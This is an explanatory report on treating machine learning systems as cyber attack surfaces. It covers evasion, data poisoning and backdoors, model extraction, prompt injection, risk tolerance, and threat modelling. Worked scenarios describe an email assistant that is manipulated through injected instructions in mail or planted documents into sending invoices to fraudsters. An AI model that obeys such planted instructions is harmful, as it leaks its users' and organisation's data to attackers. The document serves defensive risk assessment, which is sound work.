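# Assessing machine learning systems as attack surfaces: risk-based assurance and tolerance for adversarial threats

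## Adversarial attacks and the language of security risk

An adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, fail or disclose information. Spammers have made such attacks for decades by rewording mail to get it past automated filters. Machine learning now also checks identities, processes medical records, writes code and drives software agents that read mail and act on it. Each of these uses gives outsiders points where they can influence the system, learn from it or take something from it. Security engineers call the full set of these points the attack surface.

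Some argue that organisations should assess deployed machine learning systems as they assess their other cyber systems. Organisations would identify how an attacker could get in, estimate the risk, decide how much of it is tolerable, and produce evidence that the system stays within that limit. The argument uses terms for both attacks and risk, and understanding either set requires a rough idea of what a trained model is.

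### How a trained model produces an output

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each label that might fit the photograph. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Machine learning lets a computer find patterns in data without anyone programming the rules, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre explains in guidance for organisations that use AI.

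Developers collect examples together with the right answers, and a training algorithm nudges the parameters, over and over, in whatever direction shrinks the error. Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x with parameters θ, and L for a measure of how far that output lies from the correct answer y. Training on n examples then looks for the θ that makes the average error as small as possible:

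(1/n) × Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The training loss is a sum over the training examples only. Developers rely on the learned behaviour carrying over to new inputs. It mostly does when those inputs resemble the training examples, but an attacker has no reason to send inputs that do.

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, is trained in much the same way, but on text. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Further training on human-written sample answers and on people's comparisons between answers makes the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. A company that builds a product on the model then steers it with a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions placed before the user's input. The model receives the system prompt, the user's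 question and any documents the product looks up as a single sequence of text, with no separate channel for instructions.

When a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the error comes from the training data and training algorithm together and is spread over all the parameters, so nobody can find a faulty line of code to fix. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security, legal and machine learning specialists, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) warn that a repair may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible at all. They also distinguish the model, which is only the parameters, from the system, which includes the software that prepares the inputs, the sensors, any hand-written rules and the hardware. Attackers deal with the whole system, and some weaknesses appear only where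 the model interacts with the other parts.

### The main attacks

The most widely used classification of attacks is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The current edition, from March 2025, replaced one from January 2024 and updated and restructured the part on generative AI, the models that produce text or images. The guidelines are voluntary and do not cover conventional break-ins, such as attacks on the servers a model runs on, which older cybersecurity taxonomies classify.

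**Evasion** means altering an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. In the notation above, the attacker keeps θ fixed and searches for a small change δ such that f(x + δ; θ) gives the wrong label. A small change can be enough because its effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 50,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the total by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 2. Each shift is about one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, so no viewer would notice, but together they can change the label of any image whose score was within 2 of the dividing line. Deep neural networks are more complicated, but in 2013 two groups independently found that a similar search, guided by the model's gradients, works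 on them too.

Criminals seldom use gradient-based methods to attack machine learning systems. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

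In **data poisoning**, the adversary inserts or changes training examples. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a case in which someone submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, so that a malware classifier regularly retrained on such samples would misclassify that family. Poisoning can lower a model's overall accuracy, which its owners tend to notice. It can also plant a backdoor, a pattern that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever it appears in an input. A backdoored model performs normally on inputs without the pattern, so ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss it.

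**Model extraction** is the theft of a model by querying it through its normal interface. The Australian guidance gives the example of an insurer with a model that quotes prices. A competitor sends the model enough queries to build an approximate replica, and so benefits from the insurer's investment without paying for it. An attacker can also study a replica to develop further attacks, then try them on the original.

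**Extraction of private training data** exploits the fact that models tend to memorise some of what they were trained on. In November 2023 researchers reported that a simple repetitive request made ChatGPT release memorised training text, including personal information, at a far higher rate than in normal use. A weaker attack, membership inference, only establishes whether a given record was in the training set. If the training set was a study of patients with a rare disease, that can be enough to reveal a person's diagnosis.

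In **prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user or operator. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types something that overrides the system prompt. Jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, often work this way. In the indirect form, a third party hides the instructions in a web page, document or email that the system will later fetch, and the user is commonly the victim. Researchers have shown that a planted email could cause an assistant built into a mail program to forward other messages to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the problem to models receiving data and instructions through a single channel, and compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

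Their classification puts the five attacks in different places.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Control of an input, or the ability to send queries | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | In training | Control of some training data | Availability, integrity |
| Model extraction | In use | The ability to send queries | Privacy |
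| Training data extraction | In use | The ability to send queries | Privacy |
| Prompt injection | In use | The ability to send queries, or control of a document the system reads | Any of these, and limits on misuse |

Integrity here means that outputs serve the purpose the owner intended, and availability means that legitimate users can get those outputs when needed. Privacy also includes the theft of a company's model, which a traditional security specialist would classify under confidentiality.

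The results of an attack depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of it, and a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. Security researchers use white-box attacks mainly to test how a system holds up in the worst case. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, a claim that a system "resists attack" means very little.

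### Risk, and what an organisation can do about it

The vocabulary of risk is older than machine learning, and most of it still applies. Suppose the mail assistant described earlier works at a company whose inbox is full of invoices. Its vulnerability is that it may act on instructions in incoming mail. Musser and colleagues take their definition of a vulnerability from the CERT guide to vulnerability disclosure, which includes any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, written or not. The threat is a fraudster who wants to see the invoices. Risk combines likelihood, the chance that the fraudster tries and succeeds over some period, with impact, the harm if that happens.

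Suppose, with invented figures, that the company puts the likelihood at 10 per cent a year and the impact at £200,000, for an expected loss of £20,000 a year. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of an attack. The company adds one by requiring the assistant to ask an employee before it sends anything outside the company. If that lowers the likelihood to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to £4,000 a year. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are in place. Other controls reduce the impact. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping backups of a model and its training data, which don't prevent a poisoning attack but let the organisation restore a clean copy and retrain.

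The 2 per cent likelihood is the weakest part of the calculation. In 2023 Musser and colleagues noted that most known attacks on machine learning had taken place in research settings, so anyone estimating likelihood at the time had few real incidents to count. They also found deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses, for example, can defeat a face recognition system whether or not the wearer intends it.

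Risk managers usually list four responses to a risk. The company can reduce the risk, as it did with the confirmation step. It can avoid the risk by switching off the assistant or never giving it the power to send mail. It can transfer the risk through insurance or a contract that makes the supplier pay, although this moves only the financial loss and doesn't help the customers whose invoices leaked. Or it can accept the risk. As long as the system runs, the company accepts some residual risk, whether or not anyone has formally approved it. Acceptance matters more than usual for machine learning, because Musser and colleagues expected that where a full fix is impossible, developers would more often leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and rely on mitigation.

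### Security, safety and tolerance

Security concerns harm that somebody is trying to cause, while safety, in the engineer's sense, concerns harm from accident or poor design. AI companies often use "safety" more broadly to include misuse. In 2023, a federal judge in New York found at least six non-existent cases in a legal brief, which the lawyer attributed to his research with ChatGPT. No attacker was involved, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures of this kind from their taxonomy.

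Good safety figures are not evidence of security, because an adversary can choose the inputs. If a model errs on one ordinary input in 10,000, and tomorrow's inputs resemble today's, its owner can expect about the same error rate tomorrow. But an adversary who finds that one input can send it repeatedly. Average accuracy therefore does not limit the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal under a stated threat model and budget. Safety and security do overlap, since a sign classifier that stickers can confuse may also have trouble with snow.

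A test shows whether certain attacks succeeded against a certain version of a system. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can inspect, that a system meets a stated requirement. Test results are usually only part of that evidence. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations describe one moment and may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck would find. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, broke 13 published defences in a single study. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but the machine learning algorithms in common use have no equivalent proofs.

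A requirement needs a limit that engineers can test a system against. Risk tolerance sets such a limit for a particular risk, whereas risk appetite is a general attitude, such as a bank's statement that it takes a cautious view of new technology. Not all organisations use the terms consistently. The same bank might set its tolerance threshold for an assistant by deciding that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to make it disclose account details may succeed, under a given threat model and budget. NIST's taxonomy does not recommend any level of tolerance, on the ground that it depends too heavily on the application.

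That is a reasonable position for a taxonomy. As of March 2025, the taxonomy described current language models as still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection, and reported that no available mitigation fully protected against the indirect kind. It advised designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people will at some point produce malicious output. If no deployed model resists every attack, an organisation that deploys one has accepted that some attacks will succeed, knowingly or not. The taxonomy leaves others the harder task of deciding how much attacker success is acceptable, who has the right to set that limit, and on what evidence.

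## The case for assessing deployed machine learning as cyber systems are assessed

Any organisation that runs ordinary software accepts that some attacks on it will succeed. It patches what it can, watches for intruders and plans for the day one gets in. The case for treating machine learning the same way has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Deployed models are parts of information systems.
2. Adversaries can exploit them.
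3. Nobody can make them perfectly robust.
4. Cybersecurity already has institutions for managing imperfect systems.
5. Governments and organisations should therefore extend those institutions to machine learning.

The four premises are not quite enough to establish the conclusion, because someone could accept them all and still hold that trained models fail in ways those institutions cannot handle. The conclusion also depends on methods built for ordinary software working on trained models, perhaps after some adaptation, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether they will.

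### The premises

The first premise matters for security because much can go wrong outside the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui et al., 2020) describes what a team mostly at Microsoft Research found when it had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The vulnerabilities often came from the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models, though the team gave no counts. For example, one model would fail to stop an invalid input, and later models would then process data outside the range they could handle. More accurate models would not have fixed such errors. Attackers can also use most conventional methods against machine learning, such as denial of service or the abuse of insider access, according to *Attack Surface of Machine Learning*, from the think tank interface.

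The attacks already described bear out the second premise, and Rescorla (2026) states it outright in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July. It is much less clear how often such attacks happen. A year-long search of AI incident databases, led by the Australian security researcher Harriet Farlow, worked from 91 recorded AI security incidents, according to her Black Hat MEA speaker page. She presented the results in December 2025. The number is small for such a widely used technology, but it is probably an undercount. Musser and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks models and their vulnerabilities, that many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack on a model, and that organisations that do notice one rarely tell anybody.

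The argument only requires the premise about robustness to hold for people running systems today. Impossibility proofs would strengthen the premise but are not necessary. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* warns that many defences may be "imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain". Evtimov and colleagues went further in 2020, arguing that no known defence, even one nobody had broken, guaranteed protection against the attacks a deployed system was most likely to face. Researchers had mostly designed defences against tiny changes to pixels, but a real attacker can project a false stop sign onto the road.

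Microsoft's history is the usual example of how institutions for software security developed. In July 2001 the Code Red worm got into the company's web server software through an error in a single line of code. The following January Microsoft halted all new software development for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix every known security bug. This led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for catching flaws before software reaches customers. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, report that Windows Vista had 45 per cent fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91 per cent fewer than SQL Server 2000. They worked at Microsoft, and comparing a product with its successor cannot isolate the effect of one process. Still, 122 organisations had adopted the practices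 in some form. Software security also has shared institutions, such as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, and a companion system that scores its severity out of 10.

### The Australian submission of 2023

*The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy* (Farlow and Banfield, 2023) sets out the whole argument for the Australian government in a few pages, responding to a discussion paper on the country's cyber strategy for 2023 to 2030. Farlow and Banfield were the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mileva Security Labs, an AI security company. They call AI security an extension of cyber security because both deal with technical weaknesses in a system's design that leave it open to attack. They observe that AI governance frameworks typically covered explainability, proportionality and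 fairness, but rarely deliberate attack. AI security had no equivalent to the network of organisations, regulations and tools that cyber security used to assure its systems.

Farlow and Banfield made two recommendations. The first was to invest in the technical means of assurance, mitigation, control and audit, including research on adapting cyber frameworks, as MITRE had done with ATLAS, along with penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties. The second was to introduce governance frameworks, policy and legislation to guide and mandate AI security. They argued from the precedent of secure design, where large firms such as Microsoft led the way, but many of those efforts would not have lasted if regulation had not pushed less well-resourced organisations to follow. Microsoft, Facebook and Google had AI red teams by 2023, but no regulator oversaw them, and Farlow and Banfield saw a risk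 that the teams' main purpose was good publicity. They proposed that the Australian Cyber Security Centre take on AI security standards, information sharing and incident reporting.

Some of their claims go beyond the evidence. They write that attacks could have catastrophic consequences for every AI system in production, which is wrong because many such systems do low-stakes work such as recommending films. They also cite Siva Kumar and colleagues for the claim that over 90 per cent of surveyed business leaders use AI. That study's survey results contain no such figure and could hardly support one, since the researchers chose organisations that had already invested in machine learning. Neither error undermines the main argument, which depends on the similarity between machine learning and cyber security problems and not on how many firms use AI.

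More importantly, Farlow and Banfield set no tolerance level, although they recommend controls "according to a risk-based approach". A hospital that followed their advice would estimate the risk of an attack on its image classifier but still not know whether the risk was low enough to deploy it.

Farlow's later work provides part of what such a decision needs. MINT Lab's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis* describes a project she led, with US$50,000 from the Foresight Institute, to estimate how likely AI security incidents are, because researchers had studied severity much more than likelihood. The resulting framework, described as open source in a MINT Lab seminar notice, combines incident data with Bayesian modelling, which revises a rough initial estimate as evidence comes in. In *AI Threats*, a chapter of her 2026 book, Farlow recommends that threat assessments rank threats by severity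 and probability. In *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, a 2026 interview with Pandagle, she described matching controls to an organisation's maturity, so that beginners need not start with elaborate ones. This work does not set a tolerance level, so an organisation that knows the annual likelihood of an incident still has to decide what likelihood it will accept.

By December 2025 Farlow had also reversed the 2023 claim, arguing in a talk that cyber security would soon be a subset of AI security. She added that current cyber frameworks were insufficient for AI threats. Which field contains the other is mostly a question of labels. The second point matters more, because it comes from someone who had argued for extending cyber security, and it implies that the existing frameworks cannot just be copied unchanged.

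### Interviews with 28 organisations

Siva Kumar and colleagues give the most detailed picture of how prepared organisations were for attacks on machine learning at the start of the decade. They interviewed 28 organisations, 18 with more than 1,000 employees and 10 small or medium-sized. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. By the researchers' count, 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care, government and cybersecurity. All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle. The sample had no start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. If anything, these organisations should have been better prepared than most.

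Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems and lacked the tools to do so. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, which adds to both numbers the three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily.) Only five organisations claimed working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six would assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was dealing with targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Putting phishing and malware first was defensible in 2020.

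Ten organisations said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six said model theft. Only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, although researchers had studied these most. The answers add up to 29 for 28 organisations, so the exact counts may be slightly off. The interviews also revealed a misunderstanding about who was responsible for protecting against attacks. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted them, and organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to have dealt with the problem.

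Siva Kumar and colleagues then identified what machine learning lacked at each stage of ordinary software security. Developers had no curated catalogue of attacks, little secure coding guidance and few tools for finding weaknesses before a model ran. Before release, they had no automated attack tests in the deployment pipeline, and hardly anyone ran a red team. Once an attack was under way, responders had no severity scores, playbook, forensic methods or settled way to repair the model.

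Some of these gaps have since narrowed. MITRE's ATLAS is close to the catalogue that the researchers asked for. The CVE list now includes many AI products. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025, 34.6 per cent more than the year before. Girnus and colleagues work for a security vendor, and they find severe flaws especially in agent software and in servers that connect models to tools, where much of the code is conventional. So the count is better evidence that the list can handle the software around models than that it can handle weaknesses in the models themselves. The lack of knowledge may have changed least. In the 2026 interview, Farlow named literacy, among both leaders and practitioners, as the most common gap at large companies that adopt AI quickly. That is a consultant's impression, and her company trains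 people in the subject, but it fits what the 28 organisations reported.

### The 2022 workshop

In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a programme at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on. Participants discussed whether standard cybersecurity processes could cover AI vulnerabilities. Besides the problems of retraining and definition, they noted that a model's vulnerabilities may be short-lived or limited to certain copies. A model that retrains continually on new data can unintentionally gain or lose a weakness, and a company may run differently tuned copies of one model on many devices. An attack or a repair that works on one version may therefore fail on another.

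Even so, the participants did not think the differences justified separate processes. They judged the CVE list, its severity scores and established disclosure routines broad enough for many kinds of AI vulnerability. But they said organisations should not hand the work to an existing security team without training and resources, because assessing a model takes different skills.

The report makes 11 recommendations, which most participants supported, although individual authors did not necessarily endorse each one. Organisations should use a risk management framework throughout a system's life, experiment with extending existing security processes, and consult specialists in bias and robustness. They should also share information about attacks and address security from the start of development. Starting early matters because the default image processing in most machine learning libraries is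 vulnerable to evasion, and changing it after training may require substantial retraining. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems should also be transparent. Participants disagreed about how transparent they should be, but widely supported telling people when such a system is used on them.

The legal recommendations were cautious. US agencies should clarify how AI security fits within their existing powers, and legislators should leave anti-hacking law unchanged for now. To support research, machine learning and security specialists should collaborate more closely, public funding should give security more weight, and government should provide test beds or enable audits instead of only writing standards.

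A varied group of experts at the workshop found it reasonable to extend cybersecurity to AI, but the workshop did not show that this works, as the advice to "actively experiment" implies. Several participants thought AI vulnerabilities had more in common with algorithmic bias, where poor data and design choices cause the harm, than with software bugs. *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) goes further on vulnerability reporting, finding fundamental differences between cybersecurity and AI security. It is often unclear who owns a flaw, what information others need in order to learn from it, and how to report it without exposing valuable data or models. Yet the proposed remedy, an independent third party that monitors incident reporting and guides those affected, is the kind of institution that cybersecurity already has.

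### Judging a defence by what it costs the attacker

Security engineers usually try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, rather than to build a perfect system. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the principle of work factor in 1975. Evtimov and colleagues proposed applying it to machine learning, so that a small effort by the defender would force a disproportionately large effort on the attacker.

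In an invented example, a shop's chatbot can grant refunds, and each fraudulent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of winning a £150 refund. A fraudster therefore needs 50 attempts on average for one refund, which is profitable if attempts are free. If the shop blocks an account after five suspicious attempts, and each new account costs the fraudster £20 to set up, a refund takes about ten accounts on average, or roughly £200. The fraud then loses money, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

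Evtimov and colleagues found some evidence that lockouts of this kind would help. In their tests, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the model's parameters thoroughly. The difficulty of an attack also depends on how inputs reach the model. Anyone who can send an image file straight to a model can swap the picture, but someone who has to fool a camera needs a projector, or a specially made object and a good deal of knowledge about the model. With video, the team saw the effect of such objects come and go from frame to frame, so a flickering label could be a warning of attack.

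They preferred this approach to the usual research measure, robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. It assumes the attacker's abilities are fixed, and adaptive attacks had repeatedly beaten defences that scored well on it.

The cost of an attack means little without an estimate of what the attacker stands to gain. Farlow's *AI Threats* describes criminals who set up a fake hotel, with a lobby, room service and a compromised Wi-Fi network, to get into the email of a mining company's chief executive. The operation probably cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in 2024 they used that access to instruct the finance chief to wire them millions. An attacker with a political motive may not care about profit. Attacks can also get cheaper. Rescorla reports that existing AI models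 can already mount sophisticated cyber attacks, so an estimate based on human labour in 2020 may be far too high today, and defenders who rely on attacker cost have to keep re-estimating it.

### Where the analogy holds

The security measures that carry over best to machine learning are those that work without anyone knowing why a model made a mistake. Access control is the clearest example. The rule of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires, limits the damage from a manipulated language model just as it limits the damage from a hijacked web server. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege as the first principle in its guidance on AI agents, along with traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, all of which a security engineer would recognise.

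Existing supply chain controls also largely apply to machine learning. A trained model is a file, and an attacker who can alter it between training and deployment can change its behaviour or hide malicious code in it. Organisations already know how to vet suppliers, restrict who can write to a file and check that nobody has changed it. They are less familiar with securing training data. A digital signature can prove that a dataset is the one the supplier sent, but not that the data were free of poisoning when the supplier signed it.

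For logging, Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest a method taken directly from ordinary security practice. A team lists the attacks that would harm it most, runs them against its own system, and checks that it can trace them from the logs. It then sends those logs to the monitoring software its analysts already use. The logs can be hard to interpret, because an analyst who has never seen someone copy a model may not recognize a stream of odd queries as an attack.

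Incident response carries over to machine learning systems for much the same reason as access control. A team can disconnect a compromised assistant, revoke its credentials and restore an earlier version without first knowing why it failed. Working out the exact cause afterwards is harder than with ordinary software.

### Where the analogy strains

Microsoft could correct the one faulty line that Code Red exploited, but a model that misreads a sign has no such line to fix. Evtimov and colleagues found that even replacing a model could be slow, because other code relied on its outputs following a particular pattern. Some systems had to run old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data, which left known weaknesses open in the meantime. They proposed leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly. Cybersecurity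 already takes a similar approach to phishing. Companies can't patch an employee who falls for a phishing email, so they filter the mail and require a second signature on large payments. However, a filter that is itself a trained model is likely to have weaknesses of its own.

Probabilistic behaviour causes a different problem, because an attack on a language model may work once and fail the next time, whereas a conventional vulnerability is usually present or absent in a given version of a program. Even if an attack works only 1 per cent of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Engineers can handle this by reporting a success rate and the number of attempts instead of a yes or no, and they already deal with intermittent software bugs. A machine learning engineer at one of the 28 organisations asked for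 roughly this. The engineer expected no system to be immune, but wanted to know the confidence levels, the likely failures and the worst possible outcome. Probabilistic behaviour also makes attacks harder to detect, because an unusual input may be an attack or just something new to the model.

The lack of a full specification is a more serious problem. A programmer can check whether an input is too long for the memory set aside for it, but no comparably exact rule defines an invalid photograph. A self-driving car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but the large image collections used for training did not label pictures of signs separately from real signs. Data for learning to distinguish real inputs from fake ones can be scarce. Evtimov and colleagues compared a benchmark for detecting faked speech, which had 18,000 recordings, with a speech recognition dataset that had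 more than 65,000.

The best reply is that security needs a policy about what must not happen, not a complete account of correct behaviour. Nobody can specify every good answer an email assistant might give, but its owner can forbid it to forward invoices to strangers, and can test and enforce that rule. This approach works well where harm requires an action that other software can block, but badly where the model's judgement is the product. If a malware detector labels a malicious file as clean, the wrong label is itself the security failure, and no simple rule outside the model can detect such errors.

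Methods that make models harder to deceive often make them less accurate, as CSET noted in 2021. Suppose that retraining protects an image classifier against one attack but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by two percentage points. If it classifies a million images a day, it will make 20,000 more mistakes daily, even if nobody attacks it. Ordinary security measures also have drawbacks, such as slower software and irritated users, but a patch rarely makes a program worse at its main job. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that reducing the risk elsewhere in the system can make the loss of accuracy unnecessary. Where it can't, somebody has to choose between more errors and more exposure to attack. In 2023 Musser and colleagues knew of no established process for making that choice, and many of the workshop's participants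 wanted developers at least to disclose it to the people it affects.

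## Mapping the attack surface and scoring the risks

To weigh accuracy against exposure, one must know where attackers can reach a system and which weaknesses matter most. Security engineers use threat modelling to find this out. They list what is worth protecting, diagram how data moves, mark where outsiders can get in, identify plausible attackers and trace the routes those attackers could take. Then they score and rank the routes. The early steps apply to machine learning with few changes, but scoring is harder because it requires some estimate of likelihood.

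Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that runs on a language model rented from a supplier. The assistant reads incoming messages, including those from strangers, searches the company's files and can send mail. Assume for now that no control checks what it sends. The company and its figures are invented.

### Assets, data flows and entry points

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets of a typical production system, from the raw data store to the component that monitors the model's performance. The list draws on the platforms that Uber and Google use. Such systems retrain frequently on live data, which exposes them to poisoning. Most academic attacks instead target a single model trained once on a fixed dataset.

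A company that rents its model owns few of those 15 assets, because the supplier does the training. But it has others to protect, including the invoices and contracts in its files, the contents of its mailboxes, the credentials the assistant uses to open them, and its reputation, since customers tend to trust a payment request from its address.

Engineers next diagram the data flows and mark a trust boundary wherever data passes between parties with different authority, such as between the internet and the company's mail server, or between the company and the model's supplier. They cannot draw a boundary inside the model, because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. The safest assumption is that anyone whose text the model has read may influence what it does next, including which files it opens and whom it writes to.

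The entry points follow from the diagram.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Anyone who knows an employee's address | The model follows instructions in a message |
| Company files | Employees, and intruders using an employee's account | The model follows instructions in a document it retrieves |
| Requests to the assistant | Employees | Someone obtains files they have no right to open |
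| Model, software and hosting | Suppliers, and anyone who breaks into one | Malicious code runs, or an altered model misbehaves |

The last row covers the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre divides this into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services in its October 2025 guidance, which was issued with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026. Malicious code in a saved model can run as soon as someone loads the file, or it can be split up among the model's parameters, which antivirus software may not scan. In 2024, a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on its users' machines. The specialised chips that run models add their own drivers and firmware to the attack surface. Customers of a hosted service also inherit weaknesses from the provider's suppliers and from other tenants on shared equipment.

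The agency recommends that buyers obtain a bill of materials, an inventory of the data, models and software inside a product. For the email assistant, that inventory may be the only way to fill in the fourth row, since the company cannot inspect most of the components itself.

### Two catalogues of what can go wrong

A team that draws up its own list of threats will miss some, and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue can fill some of the gaps. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. The September 2025 release described in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. It also added a field that grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An analyst who treats all the techniques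 as equally well established will overestimate some threats.

ATLAS has grown quickly since. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reports that its Secure AI project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with much of the work on language models and agents. An undated article by EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, gives totals of 170 techniques and 57 case studies, probably counting sub-techniques as techniques. Part of the growth comes from the project's effort to extend the catalogue, so it doesn't show that attacks have increased at the same rate.

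The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) started from the design of a system instead of known attacks. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) split a generic system into nine components, such as datasets, learning algorithm, inputs and outputs, and asked what could go wrong in each. They found 78 risks. They wanted to avoid the early habit in software security of fixing one publicised bug after another without improving the design.

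Some of the 78 risks would be hard to find by studying past attacks. One is looping, where a model's outputs later return to it as inputs. The email assistant has this problem if it saves its own messages in the folders it searches, because a planted instruction that it copied into a reply could come back weeks later. The list also includes risks with no attacker, such as results that nobody can reproduce. McGraw and colleagues include these because they argue that an unreliable, fragile system cannot be secure.

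However, the list is awkward to use. A review in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* points out that some of the risks overlap, such as "data confidentiality" and "storage", and that the list mixes things an attacker could do with consequences. The reviewer judged the list more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing analysis. In January 2024 BIML published a version for large language models, which is the better starting point for the email assistant. A sensible team would use ATLAS to check that it had covered known techniques, and BIML's work to question its own design.

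### Attackers and their paths

An entry point becomes a threat only when someone might use it. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes recreational attackers with few resources, activists, organised criminals and state-sponsored groups. Bitton and colleagues instead describe attackers by their knowledge and by 11 kinds of access, which range from control of the whole pipeline to the ability to alter what a sensor detects. For the email assistant, the company might list a fraudster who can only send mail, an intruder with a stolen employee password, and a criminal group that tampers with software packages.

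Each of them has a different path to the invoices:

1. The fraudster sends a message containing instructions. An employee asks for a summary of the inbox, and the model follows the instructions, finds the invoices and mails them out.
2. The intruder uses the stolen password to put a document in a shared folder. The assistant retrieves it while working for someone in finance, follows the instructions inside, and uses that person's wider access to find and send the invoices.
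3. The criminal group's package runs on the assistant's server and copies its credentials. The group then reads the mailboxes directly, without having to fool the model.

Separate reviews of the network and the machine learning system miss paths like the second one. A network specialist might rate the stolen password as minor because the account gives access to little of value, while a machine learning specialist might assume that company files are trustworthy. An attacker who combines the two weaknesses can reach everything the finance department can read.

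Attack graphs can find such combinations automatically. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that takes facts about a network from scanners and vulnerability databases and applies logical rules to find every route to an attacker's goal. One of its standard rules is roughly that an attacker who can reach a program with a certain flaw can run code on the machine hosting that program. They added rules for attacks on models and facts about machine learning, such as who can write to the training data and whether the model retrains continuously.

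The demonstration used a small, deliberately vulnerable network that existed only as a description. The network had a public web server, a prediction service, and an internal store of training data from which the system retrained its model every hour. The program found two main paths to a wrong prediction. On one, the attacker queries the prediction service repeatedly and adjusts an input until the model misclassifies it. On the other, the attacker takes over the web server through a known flaw, uses it to reach the internal store, exploits a second flaw to alter the training data, and waits for the model to retrain.

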